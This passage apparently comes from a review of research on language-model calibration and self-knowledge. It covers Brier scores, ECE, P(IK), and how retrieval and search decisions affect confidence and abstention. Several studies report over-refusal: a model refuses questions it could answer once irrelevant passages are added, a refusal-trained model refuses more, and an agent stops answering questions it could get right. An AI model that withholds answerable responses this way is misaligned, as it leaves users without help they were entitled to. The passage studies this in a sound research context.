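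GPT-4 approved about 90% of its closed-book answers on Natural Questions. If a perfectly calibrated model did the same, and each approved answer were more likely right than wrong, it would get at least 45% of its answers right. GPT-4's exact-match score of 34.6% is below that minimum, but human markers accepted about 79% of answers from an earlier version, which is consistent with perfect calibration.

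### Scoring a probability

Calibration research avoids the ambiguity of a one-word verdict by asking for a probability and scoring it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability p that a model gives an answer and the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − c)²

If a model assigns 90% confidence to a right answer and 60% to a wrong one, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.185. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigned 50% to every answer would score 0.25. If the first model could reply only "True" or "False", it would call both answers true, which amounts to 100% confidence in each and a score of 0.5.

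Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its answers that were right. It doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in Yona and colleagues' example, which always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, therefore has an ECE of 0. Its Brier score is 0.24, barely better than always giving 50% confidence. Researchers often measure discrimination alone with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

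### "Mostly know" and "unwavering confidence"

The main forerunner of Ren and colleagues' study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), used probabilities throughout. In it, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters built by their employer, Anthropic.

Kadavath and colleagues' measure P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is right. The model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer with two options, "True" and "False". This is close to the posteriori judgement, except that they recorded the probability the model gave to "True" instead of its reply. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. Answers that the largest models rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than those models' answers overall. Without examples, calibration was poor,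 and P(True) was typically close to 50%.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it can answer correctly. It is a graded version of the priori judgement, but Kadavath and colleagues had to train the models to produce it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. On a story-completion test, P(IK) was low for almost every item, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the score for always giving 50%.

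P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about six points higher on questions only it could answer than on questions only the other could answer. So P(IK) contains a little information about the particular model.

P(IK) also changed when the prompt included documents, although the training had used only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Across TriviaQA, a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more. In a similar test on maths problems, hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK), while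 wrong hints for the right problem partly fooled the model. Ren and colleagues later found similar effects when they gave GPT-4 random and misleading passages.

Kadavath and colleagues' "mostly know" and Ren and colleagues' "unwavering confidence" can both be true, partly because the models were trained differently. Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied models trained only to predict text, whereas the five models in Ren and colleagues' study were also trained to follow instructions. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained on human feedback, the models' probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Dividing the log-odds between options by a single number, 2.5, largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, this adjustment turns 99% into about 86%. It doesn't change which option ranks first, so a model that answered "True" would still answer "True". We therefore can't tell from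 a one-word verdict whether such an adjustment would have made the model well calibrated.

The way Ren and colleagues asked also matters. Their prompts had no worked examples, a condition in which Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) poorly calibrated. Ren and colleagues also relied on the model to answer "Unknown", and Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models also tended to avoid this kind of answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help.

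Scoring explains some of the remaining difference. Kadavath and colleagues tested factual recall on TriviaQA, where exact wording matters less than on Natural Questions, the dataset on which Ren and colleagues found their widest gaps. A model's probabilities can therefore be quite informative about which answers are right, even if its one-word judgments are not.

### Does retrieval make models more willing to admit ignorance?

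Later tests have given mixed support to Ren and colleagues' claim that retrieval improves self-assessment. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used another model to classify each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added context may make a model more confident.

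These falls are not equally informative. GPT-4o's is small, and Gemini's starting rate of 100% probably reflects how it responded to the prompt more than what it knew, since a model that declines everything isn't distinguishing between questions. And a model should abstain less often when the documents supply answers it lacked.

Separating the cases by what the documents contain gives better evidence of a problem. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is correct. When the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required combining several facts. But the leading models still answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, so abstaining every time would also have been a mistake.

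Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence in its answer with a separate check of whether the context was sufficient. For several models, the share of given answers that were correct was 2–10% higher than with confidence alone. The gain suggests that the models' confidence did not fully reflect whether the context was sufficient.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou and colleagues controlled the passages given to the model. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. Excluding refusals, a Llama model's Brier score on an English test was 0.127 without passages. It improved to 0.026 when one of ten passages was useful and worsened to 0.192 when all ten were irrelevant.

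A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge, because the score also improves when the questions become easier. A model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy a, would score a × (1 − a), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The table compares this baseline with the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on a Chinese test.

| Passages | Accuracy of answers given | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
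|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 86.3% | 0.078 | 0.118 |
| Ten irrelevant | 16.8% | 0.261 | 0.140 |

With a useful passage, Qwen beat the constant-confidence benchmark, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Without passages it did no better than the benchmark, and with ten irrelevant passages it did much worse. These results support Ren and colleagues' claim only when the documents contain the information needed to answer the question.

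The results also depend on how confidence is measured. On the English test, with one method that asked the model to state its confidence, the Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.445 without passages to 0.139 with ten irrelevant ones, while the agreement method showed a decline.

Irrelevant passages also caused over-refusal. The published percentages imply that Qwen knew the answers to 152 of the 300 Chinese questions, as judged by repeated sampling without documents. In the test without passages, it answered 119 of these correctly and 33 wrongly, and refused none. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 54 (35.5%), answered 76 wrongly and got only 22 right. The passages were hard to dismiss because Zhou and colleagues had chosen them to resemble the question.

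Training a model to refuse did not reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, over-refusal with irrelevant passages rose to 67.8%. It fell to 27.0% when they included irrelevant passages in the training examples and taught the model to answer anyway if it knew the answer. But when one passage was useful, the share of responses that were correct answers or proper refusals fell from 86.3% before the training to 78.7%.

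Joren and colleagues found fewer refusals with retrieval, while Zhou and colleagues found more when every passage was irrelevant. One reason for the difference is that the models refused at very different rates without documents. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions and Qwen on only 2.7%, so Claude's rate could not rise much and Qwen's could hardly fall. The other likely reason is that Joren and colleagues' documents often contained enough to answer the question, while Zhou and colleagues' irrelevant sets never did. Ren and colleagues' give-up rates also rose or fell depending on the passages.

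### Stated confidence with noisy passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage after reading three retrieved passages. Averaged over four question sets, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.409 to 0.583, depending on the model and search method. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier judgement that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory. The models were therefore badly calibrated with retrieval, but the comparison has no closed-book baseline, so it cannot show whether retrieval was the cause.

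A controlled experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They started with one passage that supported the right answer and added two others. When the added passages were irrelevant, the models' average confidence rose and their calibration worsened, even though the useful passage was still there. Calibration worsened most when the added passages supported a wrong answer. The models' confidence stayed about as high as with the useful passage alone, although the evidence conflicted.

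Liu and colleagues then trained the models on about 2,000 examples in which the model first judged whether each passage was useful, then answered and stated its confidence. In tests with constructed noisy passages, average ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296. Putting the same rules in the prompt, without training, achieved roughly half that improvement, lowering ECE to about 0.350. Training on the answers and confidence figures without the passage judgements left it at 0.406. Learning to assess the passages therefore seems to have mattered more than learning what confidence to state. Average ECE remained above 0.25 even after the full training. Larger models may behave differently.

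### Choosing when to search

Ni and colleagues tested selective retrieval in an early follow-up to Ren and colleagues' preprint. Their most accurate method with the dense retriever warned ChatGPT about punishment, asked it to explain its answer, and supplied a passage only when it was unsure. On 500 Natural Questions items, ChatGPT received a passage for 22.6% of them and scored 55.6%, compared with 50.6% when it always received the retriever's top passage.

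Most of that gain came from the prompt. With the same prompt and no retrieval, ChatGPT scored 53.6%, so the passages added only two points. When Ni and colleagues used passages known to contain the answer, ChatGPT scored 80.0% when it always received them and only 64.6% with the selective method. ChatGPT had been certain of many wrong answers that a good passage would have corrected.

Newer models can decide when to search. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. Their choices therefore gave some indication of their limits.

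The October 2026 study *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "not enough information". Half were about news published on 17–18 November 2025, which was after the models' training as far as the researchers knew. The other half were general questions with widely known answers. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions, but each searched on only 2 of the 200 general ones.

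The two kinds of question were easy to tell apart. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with 1 of the 200 general questions. GPT-5 mini still searched on 82% of the news questions without such cues, and Grok on 77%, so the cues explain only part of the result. But a question about one day's gold price in New Delhi looks different from a textbook question even without a date. The general questions were also so easy that every model got at least 98.5% right without searching. A harder test would include questions about old, obscure facts, only some of which the model could answer without searching.

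The study ran each question only once, and some of the answer keys were wrong. Every model except GPT-5 mini received an instruction to search only for current or obscure information. The search records for Gemini 2.5 Flash were unusable and those for Claude 3.5 Haiku were unreliable, which leaves only three models whose choices about when to search are reasonably clear.

Differences between products can also reflect how readily each one searches in general. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to several systems. GPT searched on 14% of them and Claude on 83%. This gap seems too large to come only from differences in what the models know.

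A model may also recognize a gap in its knowledge and still not search for the answer. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Mistral Small did not search on 152 of the news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information" even though it had a search tool. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite failure, in which models kept searching when they should have stopped. They gave agents a search tool that returned unrelated paragraphs. The agents judged 97–100% of these results useless, but after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.
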